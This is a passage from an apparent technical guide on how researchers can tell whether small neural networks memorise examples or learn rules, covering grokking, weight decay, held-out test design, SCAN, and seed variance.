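Suppose, for illustration, that G is 0.1 and C is 100,000. For 0110 and 1100, m is 4, and the training set contains 127 continuations of up to six bits. The right-hand side of the original condition is then 127 × 10,000 = 1.27 million, which exceeds C, so the states can merge. For 11 and 00, m is 2 and there are 511 continuations, so the right-hand side is 511 × 100 = 51,100, which is below C, and the states stay apart. If the training strings stopped at six bits, 0110 and 1100 would have only seven continuations. The right-hand side would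 fall to 70,000, and these states would stay apart too. If larger starting weights raised G to 0.5, the right-hand side would be at most about 2,000 for histories of any length, and no states would merge.

In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and the two states in each pair agreed on every future answer. The researchers then varied the scale of the starting weights and the amount of training data, and tested each network on 30 strings of 100 bits. Every network fitted its training set. Networks with large starting weights or too little data scored 0.5 on the long strings, which is chance. Those with small enough starting weights and enough data scored 1.0, and the boundary between the two outcomes was sharp.

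The networks that learned parity still had far more than the two states they needed. The merger condition explains some of the extra states, since short histories such as 11 and 00 may never merge. Some pairs that met the length condition also stayed apart, possibly because training never brought them close together. A standard procedure that combines states producing the same outputs for all later inputs reduced them to the two-state rule. Duplicate states are therefore not evidence of lookup, because new inputs in these networks still lead back to existing states rather than outside them, as they would in a lookup solution.

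Van Rossem and Saxe also ruled out that all the states were moving closer together, since the average distance between them never fell. They saw similar results on randomly generated tasks with up to seven states and with another type of unit. But the theory only covers pairs of states that are already close together, and it leaves out weight penalties and random noise in training.

The state-merging explanation also fits transformers less well. A transformer doesn't pass its state back through the same step, so merging two states can't create a loop that handles strings of any length. In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction on a clock face, the researchers found no clear merging in the hidden layer. The attention patterns did split and then merge, but the number of states counted depended on a hand-picked cut-off for treating two patterns as the same. With a much higher or lower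 cut-off, the researchers would have counted either one state or the maximum number at every stage.

### Grokking and the cost of storage

The recurrent network built its tree before it learned the rule. Grokking, seen earlier with the thirty-digit strings, is a more extreme case of this delay. Power, Burda and colleagues named it in 2022. They had trained small transformers on clock-face arithmetic, and accuracy on held-out inputs rose from low to perfect long after the networks had fitted the training set.

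In these tasks, the network scores every possible answer, and the loss depends on how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. Larger weights can widen this lead, so the loss keeps pushing the weights up even after the network gets every training example right. Weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, pushes them down. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that training gradually shifts towards whichever mechanism produces a given lead with a smaller sum of squared weights.

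They call such a mechanism a circuit. Their explanation requires a lookup circuit that forms quickly and a rule circuit that forms more slowly but needs less weight to produce the same scores. The network first fits the training set by lookup. As the rule circuit grows, weight decay shrinks the lookup circuit, and held-out accuracy rises. The researchers built a simple simulation with two fixed answer tables, one for each circuit, whose strengths could change. When the rule circuit grew more slowly and needed less weight, the simulation showed the delay before held-out performance improved. When they increased the weight the rule circuit needed, held-out performance never improved. When both circuits grew at the same speed, there was no delay.

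Lookup needs extra weight to store each new example, while a rule that already covers the example needs none. As an invented comparison for the 81-pair addition task, suppose that storing one pair takes 1 unit of squared weight, and that a circuit for the rule takes 40 units however many pairs it has to answer.

| Training pairs | Cost of lookup | Cost of the rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
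| 17 | 17 | 40 | lookup |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | neither |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | the rule |

The weight decay penalties for lookup and the rule are equal at 40 pairs, the critical dataset size. Weight decay favours lookup below this size and the rule above it. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays at 40.

Varma and colleagues tested this account on addition on a clock face with 113 hours, which has 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. To measure lookup alone, they trained networks on random answers. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The size of the weights needed varied a good deal between random seeds, and some lookup networks needed smaller weights than some rule networks.

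The account also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned. The researchers trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training on only some of them. When they kept fewer than a certain number of pairs, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, even though they had added no new or contradictory examples. They named this "ungrokking". The drop occurred at almost exactly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the table would suggest.

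Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might keep a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with partial held-out accuracy, which was 83% in the example they show. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully.

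Such mixtures are normal in the kernel model of the addition task, where the slope changes gradually with the data. According to Varma and colleagues, the transition in clock-face arithmetic is sharp because no circuits fall between lookup and the rule in efficiency and learning speed. A toy task that allows partial solutions may have no clear critical size.

On very small tasks, even the largest possible training set may be too small for the rule to have a lower sum of squared weights than lookup. In the hand-built parity networks for three bits, the lookup network has one unit for each of the eight strings. Each unit has three input weights of ±1 and an output weight of ±1, so the squared weights add up to 8 × 4 = 32. The counting network has nine input weights of 1 and output weights of 2, −4 and 4, which gives 9 + 36 = 45. (Both sums leave out the thresholds.) Rescaling each unit to minimise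 its squared weights changes the totals to about 28 and 35, so lookup still has the lower total. Other designs might have lower totals than either, but these two show that the rule isn't automatically the low-weight solution. For longer strings, the rule soon has the lower total, because each extra bit doubles the size of the lookup table.

### Does a weight penalty favour the rule?

Experimenters often add weight decay hoping to steer a network towards simple solutions, and several results support this. In a supplementary experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on the four operations, leaving both orders of the last pair out of the training set. Stronger weight decay and larger learning rates each made the networks give the rule's answer more often. In the map of settings from the 2025 follow-up, networks moved towards the rule as weight decay increased and the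 starting weights got smaller.

The opposite happens in ungrokking. Networks that had already learned the rule went back to lookup when they continued training with weight decay on a small enough dataset. So weight decay favours whichever solution has the smaller sum of squared weights, which is the rule only when there is enough data.

The results also seem to conflict on whether the strength of the penalty matters. It changed how often networks gave the rule's answer in the four-operations task, but made almost no difference in the ungrokking experiment. Training length may explain this. Varma and colleagues trained until their networks stopped changing, and they expect the strength of the penalty to affect how soon a network groks. The four-operations runs ended after 210 passes through the data, so the stronger penalty may only have made the same change happen sooner.

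Squared weights are also a poor measure of simplicity. In the kernel model of addition, the lowest-penalty fit to the pair (3, 0) stored part of the answer, even though the rule alone would have fitted the pair. A penalty on squared readout weights therefore reduces storage compared with a pure lookup table, but doesn't eliminate it.

A network can learn a rule without a penalty, as Van Rossem and Saxe's networks did. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly and less reliably. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, and suspect that gradient descent itself favours solutions similar to those weight decay favours. Weight decay also did not affect the point at which Jermyn's copying networks switched from examples to features.

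Weight decay does not guarantee that a network trained on 17 addition pairs will learn the rule, and it may even favour lookup. It is better to repeat the run with several weight-decay strengths and training-set sizes and see whether the held-out answers change.

### The size of the network

A larger network has more room to store examples, so one might expect small networks to learn rules and large ones to memorise. Song and Ye (2026) tested a version of this idea in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They trained small two-layer transformers of many widths to do division on clock faces with a prime number of hours. Each network trained on half of the possible pairs, and they used ten seeds for each combination of width and clock face.

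To measure how much the networks could store, researchers first trained them on random answers. A network held about 0.785 bits per weight. The training set for the 113-hour clock face has 6,328 pairs, and storing arbitrary answers to all of them takes about 43,000 bits. By this estimate, a network needs roughly 55,000 weights to memorise the set.

The smallest networks could not fit the training set. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule with no delay, including networks well above the size needed to memorise the training set. Networks had to be larger still before every run memorised first and generalised later.

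Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorisation and generalisation. They estimated memorisation time by training on random answers that needed the same amount of storage, and they timed generalisation on the division task. Both are faster in larger networks, but memorisation speeds up more. Their fitted curve for memorisation gives about 3,100 passes through the data when the answers would fill half of the network's capacity, and about 190 when they would fill a quarter. Once memorisation is faster than generalisation, the network can store the answers before it finds the rule.

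Across ten clock faces, the size at which the two times crossed predicted the order of the grokking sizes almost perfectly. The actual grokking size was typically about 32% smaller than predicted, so the method needs adjusting for each task and set of training options. The researchers also predicted that beyond about 168 hours, no network of any size would grok in all ten runs. They found no exceptions at 193, 197 or 199 hours, but five at 173, 181 and 191.

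Song and Ye acknowledge that a network may also be memorising while it learns the division rule, so the time they record for generalisation isn't a pure measure of it. Their tests of different starting scales were inconclusive because they could identify both the crossing point and the start of grokking in only five cases.

The larger networks that grokked eventually learned the rule. In this study, size affected whether networks memorised first, which matters most if an experimenter stops training early. A large network may then look like a lookup table when a smaller one trained on the same data already answers new inputs correctly.

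### When to stop training

People commonly save time by stopping training as soon as every training answer is right, but this is a poor way to tell whether a network will learn a lookup table or the rule. When the training loss of Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network reached zero, its states still formed a nearly complete tree, with a separate state for almost every history, and had only just begun to merge. If they had stopped there, they would have found chance performance on long strings. Later in the same run, the network computed parity perfectly.

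Training for a fixed, longer time doesn't fully solve the problem. Varma and colleagues report, citing Power and colleagues, that the delay before grokking grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. Suppose an experimenter trains networks on 20%, 30% and 50% of the possible inputs for the same number of passes and finds good held-out accuracy only at 50%. The two smaller sets may be below the critical size, or the networks trained on them may need more time. Using the same number of weight updates for every run instead would leave the same doubt.

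Large starting weights can also delay generalisation. Varma and colleagues describe work by other researchers who produced grokking on non-algorithmic tasks by starting with very large weights. The networks memorised quickly, but weight decay took a long time to shrink the weights enough for the networks to generalise. If a network from such a run is found to be using lookup, the reason could be the size of its starting weights, the length of training, or both.

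Recording held-out accuracy throughout training shows whether it was still rising when the run ended. A flat curve is only weak evidence that the network won't learn the rule, since grokking begins with a long flat stretch. An experimenter who sees one can continue a few runs well past the point where training accuracy peaked, or start again with smaller initial weights. If held-out accuracy still doesn't rise, the safest claim is that the network didn't learn the rule under those settings within that training time.

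## Choosing which inputs to hold out

A held-out score is hard to interpret without knowing what a network that hasn't learned the rule would score. In the 81-pair addition task, pure lookup gets 12.5% of the held-out pairs right. In a yes/no task where 90% of the answers are "no", a network that stores its examples and otherwise answers "no" would score about 90%. An experimenter can calculate these scores before training, and can choose test inputs for which the rule and the alternatives give different answers.

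### Working out what each rival would answer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the rule.
2. List the simpler solutions that also fit every training example.
3. Calculate the answer each of them gives on every input that could go into the test.
4. Keep the inputs where rivals disagree with the rule, and check that every rival gets at least one of them wrong.

Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers from 1 to 3, and the right answer is "yes" if their sum is even. The training set has five of the nine pairs: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which are "yes", and (1, 2) and (2, 3), which are "no". At least five solutions besides the even-sum rule fit these examples.

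Two of them are lookup tables that differ only in their default answer. One returns "no" for any pair it hasn't stored, and the other returns the majority label, which is "yes" for three of the five training pairs. A nearest-neighbour solution copies the answer of the closest training pair. For (2, 1), the closest pairs are (1, 1) and (2, 2), so it returns "yes". The shortcut "yes if the two numbers are equal" also fits.

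The fifth rival adds a value for each component, u(a) + v(b), as in the addition task, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The training set determines its answers on all four remaining pairs. For example, u(1) + v(1) and u(2) + v(2) must both be positive, while u(1) + v(2) must be negative. Subtracting the negative total from the sum of the two positive ones leaves u(2) + v(1), which must therefore be positive. So this solution outputs "yes" for (2, 1), although 2 + 1 is odd.

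| Solution | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the rule | yes | yes | no | no | 4 |
| lookup, default "no" | no | no | no | no | 2 |
| lookup, majority default | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| nearest neighbour | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| sum over components | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| "yes if equal" | no | no | no | no | 2 |

The pair (3, 1) is a poor test on its own, because three of the five rival solutions get it right. No single pair rules out all five, but (1, 3) and (2, 1) together do. Three solutions that ignore the sum score exactly 50%, so that score wouldn't mean the network had half learned the rule.

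The test can't distinguish "yes if equal" from lookup with a default of "no", because both give the same answers on all four pairs in the table. Telling them apart requires changing the training set, for example by holding out (2, 2) as well. The shortcut would output "yes" for that pair, and the lookup table would output "no".

### What different kinds of split can rule out

Researchers usually pick test inputs at random. A network that works as a lookup table fails such a test, but one that reuses large pieces of its training examples can pass it easily. The best-known demonstration is Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has a fixed sequence of actions as its answer; for "jump thrice", it is JUMP JUMP JUMP. They trained 180 designs of recurrent network, five times each, and held out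 different commands in each experiment.

In the first experiment, the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands, and the best design got 99.8% of the rest right. One design still got about 93% right when it trained on only 4% of the commands. These scores are weaker evidence for a rule than they seem, because the test commands had a lot in common with the training commands. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new as a whole, but each half appeared 83 times in the training set. A network could answer by joining two familiar halves, without having learned how to build either of them from words.

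In the second experiment, the training commands needed up to 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best design averaged 20.8% accuracy. Lake and Baroni then forced the networks to continue until the output had the correct length, to check whether they were stopping too early. This raised the best design's accuracy to 60.2%, which means that much of its failure came from stopping at the wrong point. Even with this help, it got about 96% of the 24-action commands right but only 23% of the 48-action ones.

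In the third experiment, the networks trained on one command only by itself, along with every command that didn't involve it. The test commands then used it in combinations such as "jump twice". The best score was 90.3% when the isolated command was "turn left" and 1.2% when it was "jump". The networks did better with "turn left" because its action also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so they had trained on it in many contexts, whereas the action JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump".

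The networks' internal states support the same explanation. The state for "run" was similar to those for "look" and "walk", while the state for "jump" was not close to that of any other command. Accuracy on new combined "jump" commands improved gradually as the researchers added others to the training set, from 38.3% with eight to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A network that had learned "twice" as a rule for any verb wouldn't need 32 examples to apply it to "jump".

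A network with a high score can also have odd gaps in what it has learned. In a typical run of one design on "turn left", all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network correctly handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". A list of the errors is therefore worth keeping even when the score is 90%.

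Other researchers disputed what the "jump" test measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failures to networks memorising biases in the training set, and reports much better results from a design that handles word order and word meaning separately. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up test that only rearranged familiar words, as in "jump around right". This removed the objection that "jump" was almost a new word, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned to combine words by rule.

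Tests on new combinations can also vary in difficulty. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) used pictures of coloured shapes that a network had to move. They trained on four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and direction and tested on the other four. Three of these differed from a training combination in one respect, and the fourth differed in two. A transformer got about 40% of the pictures right on the three easier combinations and none on the harder one. A network designed to copy whole rows and columns of pixels got 100% on both. It failed when the task was to rotate the shapes, so its perfect score came from a built-in bias that happened to suit moving them. The researchers therefore recommend looking inside a network even after it passes such a test.

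| Held-out inputs | What a high score rules out | What could still produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| random cells of a table | stored answers with a fixed default | copying from close neighbours, reusing large pieces |
| new combinations of familiar components | storing each combination as one item | a shortcut or built-in preference that suits these combinations |
| new symbols | storing a value for each symbol | a similarity between symbols that happens to predict the answer |
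| longer inputs | storing a separate answer for each training length | a method that breaks down at still greater lengths |

Whether a network seems to have memorised its training examples or learned a general rule depends on which inputs the experimenter withholds. If the task is to apply two functions in turn, withholding a few inputs to a pair the network saw in training is a weaker test than withholding the pair altogether.

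### Rules and exemplars

A network can fail on a new combination of features because it never learned the relevant feature, or because it learned that feature but also relies on others. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* describes a way to tell these causes apart by changing the training set and testing on the same held-out combination each time. In the paper's example, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The test object is always a green circle.

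| Training set | Examples | A learner that uses colour alone | A learner that compares all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | "dax", but the data fit a shape rule equally well | undecided |
| zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | "dax" | "dax" |
| partial exposure | the zero-shot examples and a purple circle (fep) | "dax" | undecided |

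The cue-conflict set measures which feature the network learns more easily. The zero-shot set checks that it has learned colour and can apply it to a new shape. The extra purple circle in the partial-exposure set makes no difference to a learner that uses colour alone, but to one that compares all features, the green circle now resembles a dax in colour and a fep in shape. The researchers therefore score reliance on exemplars as zero-shot accuracy minus partial-exposure accuracy, so a learner that follows the rule scores zero.

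The first check of the score used points in a plane. A linear classifier, which can only use each feature separately, scored zero. A method that classifies points by their similarity to the training examples scored high. Neural networks fell in between, and wider ones relied more on this similarity.

The next experiment used film reviews. The network had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the irrelevant feature was the word "film". When no training reviews contained "film", a small recurrent network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. When "film" also appeared in training, but only in reviews of one sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1% on test reviews that contained "film" and had the opposite sentiment. The network could judge sentiment without the word, but it used the word when the training data linked it to one sentiment.

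As a result, more data can lower the score. In one experiment, researchers trained an image network to tell men from women in photographs of faces. When the training set included blond women but no blond men, the network classified 60% of blond men correctly. When the researchers removed the blond women as well, it classified 75% correctly. Someone who tests a toy network under only one of these conditions could easily attribute the result to the network rather than to the choice of training examples.

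### When the training data leave the answer open

If a network outputs "no" for (1, 3) in the three-by-three example, its answer is reasonable, because "yes if equal" fits the training pairs as well as the intended rule does. It would be unfair to treat that answer as evidence that the network can't learn rules, but testing the pair is still a good way to find out which rule it learned.

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) gives a cleaner example. The outputs for 2, 4, 6 and 8 are the same numbers, and people asked for the output for 7 say 7. But a function that copies even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones also fits the four examples, and it gives 6.

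A network that takes and produces four-digit binary numbers is likely to output 6 (0110) when given 7 (0111). The training numbers, 0010, 0100, 0110 and 1000, all end in 0. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, and the input unit for the last digit is always at 0 in training, so the weights leading from it stay at their starting values. The output unit for the last digit is trained only to produce 0, and because it has its own incoming weights, learning to copy the first three digits doesn't teach the network to copy the fourth.

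Marcus argued that the kinds of network then popular in psychology could not extend such a rule beyond what he called the training space, however well they fitted the examples. He conceded that the four examples leave the answer open, but objected that people reliably infer the copying rule and these networks don't learn it, which makes the networks poor models of human thinking. Whether a network stores its examples is a different question, because a network that copies every unseen even number correctly but fails on all the odd ones has not stored its examples one by one.

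Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, worked out which function networks tend to learn when more than one fits the training data. Their inputs are strings of bits written as +1 and −1. Any function of these bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of the bits, and its degree is the largest number of bits in one product. For example, x₁x₂, which is +1 when the two bits are equal and −1 when they differ, has degree 2.

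If we hold out every input in which both bits are −1, x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives the same answers as x₁x₂ on the other three combinations, and its degree is 1 instead of 2. On the held-out combination, it gives −3 instead of +1. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on this task with 15 input bits, 13 of them irrelevant. Averaged over ten runs, the learned function was very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. Abbe and colleagues also proved that very wide networks with fixed random features do the same when there are many irrelevant bits and the units are of a suitable type. Kernel models make the same error on two-bit parity.

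If one bit never changes in training, the lowest-degree solution ignores it. For example, when x₁ is always +1, x₁x₂ and x₂ give the same answers, and the network learns x₂. The last digit in the copying task also never changes in training, so the lowest-degree output for it is a constant.

The same preference explains some failures on longer inputs. A network with a separate input for each position in a string may train only on strings whose later positions are set to a fixed filler value. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree solution then doesn't depend on those positions. If a solution did depend on them, replacing them with their filler value would simplify its terms and still fit the training set, so it couldn't have been the lowest-degree solution.

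A recurrent network uses the same weights at every position, so a longer string doesn't involve any untrained weights. Van Rossem and Saxe could therefore reasonably test their parity networks on strings much longer than those they were trained on. The same test would make little sense for a network with a separate input for each bit.

Very small experiments may not follow the lowest-degree pattern. In one test by Abbe and colleagues, the answer was the product of four bits, one of which was fixed in training. When the input contained only those four bits, a transformer came close to learning the full product. Adding a few irrelevant bits made it learn the lower-degree solution instead. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers learned a mixture of the two, and large learning rates could increase the higher-degree part. So an experimenter can't assume that a toy network will fill in missing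 answers in any particular way, and a correct answer on an undetermined input may depend on details such as the number of irrelevant bits.

Before training, the experimenter should check that every input and output unit takes more than one value in the training set, which catches the worst cases. If a unit doesn't, the experimenter can change the training set or present the test as a measure of which rule the network tends to learn. Zhang and colleagues chose the second option for their held-out pair of operations, which had no natural right answer.

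### Symbols the network has never seen

New symbols are the hardest case to judge, because the result depends on how the experimenter encodes them. A person who has learned to accept AA and BB and reject AB can also accept YY and reject YZ. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) points out that a learning algorithm may be unable to do this if Y and Z were absent from training, depending on how its inputs are encoded and how it is trained. If each symbol has its own input unit, the weights from the units for Y and Z are untrained.

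In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) represented each symbol as a list of d random numbers and trained a network to tell whether two symbols were the same. They drew the training pairs from a fixed set of symbols, then tested the network on pairs of entirely new symbols.

Four hidden units are enough to do this fairly well. Let s be the total of the numbers in the first symbol and t the total in the second. Two units together compute |s + t|, the size of the sum, and the other two compute |s − t|. The output is

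|s + t| − ρ|s − t|,

where a positive result means "same" and ρ is a weight. If the symbols are identical, the second part is zero and the answer is always right. If they differ, the output is negative with probability (2/π) × arctan(ρ), which is 94% for ρ = 10. None of the four units responds to a particular symbol, so this is a rule solution. Trained networks with many more hidden units developed the same two types of unit.

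The number of symbols a network needed in training depended on how much its hidden features changed. For networks whose features changed a lot, an approximate formula derived in the paper gives an accuracy on new symbols of about 91% after training on three symbols and 97% after five, regardless of the symbols' length, d. For networks with nearly fixed features, the number of symbols needed can grow with the square of d, so doubling d could mean training on four times as many. Simulations agreed with both predictions.

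The researchers found the same pattern with pictures of random dots and shapes made from five squares. On photographs, where the task was to tell whether two pictures belonged to the same class, more feature learning generally helped, but the network whose features changed most did worst. They suspect it overfitted.

This partly answers Marcus, since an ordinary network learned sameness from a handful of symbols and applied it to new ones. But the new symbols were new combinations of numbers on input units that had all been active in training, and the single output unit had learned to give both answers. The odd binary numbers, by contrast, needed an output that had never occurred in training. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest checking whether a "new" symbol uses parts of the network that training has already adjusted.

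### How many held-out inputs are enough

Tiny tasks often have tiny test sets. Suppose a network gets a fraction e of all new inputs wrong, and the experimenter tests it on n of them, chosen at random. The probability of seeing no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest e that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Held-out inputs, all answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
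|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A network that gets half of all new inputs wrong can still get all four held-out inputs right. If the answers are yes or no, a network that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of doing this.

The bound applies to a random sample from a larger set. It is unnecessary for the 81-pair task because the 64 held-out pairs are all the unseen inputs. If the 64 test inputs were instead a random sample of long parity strings, the bound would still allow an error rate of up to 4.6%.

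Chosen inputs can rule out a rival rule with fewer tests than random ones. A rival rule that is wrong on a quarter of all inputs has a 32% chance of passing a test of four random inputs. If the experimenter chooses inputs on which that rule is always wrong, a single correct answer from the network rules it out. But this only works for rules the experimenter has thought of, while a random sample also gives some protection against the others. A good test set for a toy task contains both kinds of input, scored separately.

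*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a network trained on two family trees with the same structure and twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "father", the network had to name everyone who fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so the encoding contained no information about who was related to whom. Hinton wanted the network to discover useful features, such as a person's age, and to use them in inferences that apply to many facts. For instance, if a unit represents "old", the network can infer that an old person's husband is also old.

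The two family trees use twelve relationships, from father and mother to nephew and niece, and give 104 questions that have an answer. If a network trains on 100 of them and gets the other four right, the upper bound on its error rate for questions held out this way is still 53%.

A network could also answer many of the questions about these trees by copying the answer for a sibling or a spouse, as long as that answer was in the training set. Colin and Charlotte are brother and sister, so they have the same father, mother, uncles and aunts. Husbands and wives have the same sons, daughters, nephews and nieces. By the same count, copying works for 72 of the 104 questions and fails on the other 32, which ask for a husband, wife, brother or sister. If four questions are picked at random, there is a 22% chance that copying works for all of them.

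Holding out only a few facts also makes the task easier. Hinton's network generalised poorly when many facts were missing from its training set. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton later presented a method that they say generalises better on the family task than any earlier published method. An experimenter testing a small network on this task could hold out a different four questions in each of 26 runs, to cover all 104, and separately report the score on the 32 that the network can't answer by copying.

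## Repeating the run and adding control runs

A good test set can show which rule one trained network follows, but not whether another run would give the same result. Each run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The same network can learn a different solution from the same data when the seed changes. An experimenter needs many runs to tell how often each solution appears, and control runs to compare them with.

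### Fifty thousand runs of one experiment

In *Memorize or generalize?* (2018), Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni trained 50,000 copies of a small recurrent network to apply lookup tables one after another. Each table gives a 3-bit output for every 3-bit input, and no two inputs share an output. The entries are arbitrary, so a network can only memorise them. The general rule to learn is how to combine the tables. For example, table g turns 001 into 110, and table c turns 110 into 111. Given the code "gc" and the string 001, the network should apply g, then c, and output both results in order as 110111.

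Eight tables make 64 compositions, counting a table followed by itself. Each network trained on a million examples of single tables, then on another million that also included compositions. The researchers withheld two of the eight input strings from each composition, which gave 128 test items. By the end of training, most networks had mastered their training inputs.

The researchers had already checked that a network of this design could represent the rule. They worked out how 29 hidden units could record which table to apply next, and trained the units to follow that scheme. This network learned the table entries from single tables only, yet it got 96% of all single-table and composed items right. The networks in the main experiment had 60 hidden units, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain their failures.

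Most of the networks did fail. The mean score on the 128 test items was 19.6%. About 2% of the networks scored above 80%, and 0.75%, or roughly 375, scored above 90%.

For the control, the researchers trained 1,000 networks with scrambled codes, so that "gc" no longer stood for any particular pair of tables. These networks averaged 4.56%, and none came close to 80%. The average was almost three times the 1 in 64 expected from guessing six bits at random. The networks could still use coincidences in the tables, such as two tables that give the same output for the same string.

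The control doesn't rule out every other way of reaching 19.6%. Because no table repeats an output, the six training answers for a composition leave only two possible first halves and two possible second halves for the withheld inputs. A network that memorised each composition and guessed from the remaining halves would be right 25% of the time (calculated here, not in the paper). Scrambled codes make both this strategy and combining tables impossible, so the gap between 4.56% and 19.6% is weak evidence that the average network combined tables. Scores above 80% are much stronger evidence, because such guessing would almost never produce them.

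### Codes that work as names

A network could get the withheld inputs right by reading "gc" as "apply g, then c". It could also memorise "gc" as the name of one procedure, just as someone can know what "breakfast" means without thinking of "break" and "fast".

To find out which, the researchers shuffled the codes consistently. The code "db", for instance, might always mean table a followed by table h. A network that read codes letter by letter would have had trouble, because it had learned other meanings for d and b from the single tables. But the scores of 5,000 networks trained this way were distributed much as before. *Memorize or generalize?* concludes that even the best networks had memorised each code as an indivisible name. In further experiments, networks did not generalise well to compositions they had never trained on.

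The high-scoring networks still reused the same tables across compositions. Six examples of "gc", with the intermediate results included, are enough to identify its two tables, and other compositions that use those tables supply the missing entries. So these networks applied a general rule to new inputs for a familiar code, but memorised which tables each code referred to.

The researchers also trained 7,000 networks on compositions without the single tables. The share scoring above 90% rose to 5.55%, although more networks also fell to the level of the control. Networks can therefore succeed without training on the single tables. The researchers suspect that successful networks learn their own version of the tables while learning the compositions.

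### How many seeds it takes

If 0.75% of runs succeed, the chance that ten runs all fail is 0.9925¹⁰, or about 93%.

| Share of runs that succeed | Chance of a success in ten runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 7% | 398 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 5.55% | 44% | 53 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |

Someone who trained ten of these networks would probably conclude that the design can't learn to combine tables, while someone who trained 400 and published only the best would probably give the opposite impression. At least one of the 50,000 networks got every test item right, but one perfect score is little evidence of how the other 49,999 did.

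The mean alone can also be misleading. A mean of 19.6% could come from networks that all score about 20%, or from about a fifth of them scoring 100% and the rest scoring 0%. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the scores split into a high group and a low group. As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs rose gradually.

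Zhao and colleagues therefore report both the share of runs that scored above 20% and the mean score of those runs. Reporting both matters most when the two move in different directions. On a counting task, the mean across all runs fell over some ranges of network size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs did not get worse.

Anyone who selects the best run should test it again on fresh inputs, since its score may be partly luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares how networks with different seeds rank on two test sets, scored by how often one can prove that a small change to an image leaves the network's answer unchanged. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for pictures of frost on Mars. Retesting is unnecessary when the held-out set already contains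 every unseen input, as in the 81-pair addition task, although the best run still isn't a typical one.

### The draw of the starting weights and their size

Liška and colleagues also investigated why some networks succeeded and others failed. They trained 1,000 more networks from the starting weights of one that had scored 100%, and another 1,000 from the starting weights of one of the worst. The two sets of scores had similar distributions. They concluded that success depended on the order of the training examples rather than the particular starting weights.

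This is consistent with the evidence that initialisation scale matters. Liška and colleagues drew every starting weight from the same range, −0.1 to 0.1, so the individual weights differed between runs but their typical size did not. Their experiment doesn't show what would have happened with weights between −1 and 1.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), a study of grokking, covers ten combinations of settings, each trained from five different sets of starting weights. The draw of starting weights had a similarly small effect, accounting for only about 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of the time to grok. It mattered more near the boundary between settings that led to grokking and settings that didn't, where it could determine whether a network grokked within 150,000 steps.

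### Success rates at 12,000 parameters

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (July 2026), Ootani applied the many-seeds approach to a transformer with 11,856 weights. Every run started from the same weights, which came from earlier training on a small amount of English text. The seed changed only the choice and order of training examples. A run counted as a success if its held-out accuracy reached 70% at any point.

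One task was to add two digits and give the last digit of the sum, with 80% of the 100 possible pairs in training. The success rate depended heavily on weight decay:

| Weight decay | Share of runs that succeeded | Mean of the best held-out accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

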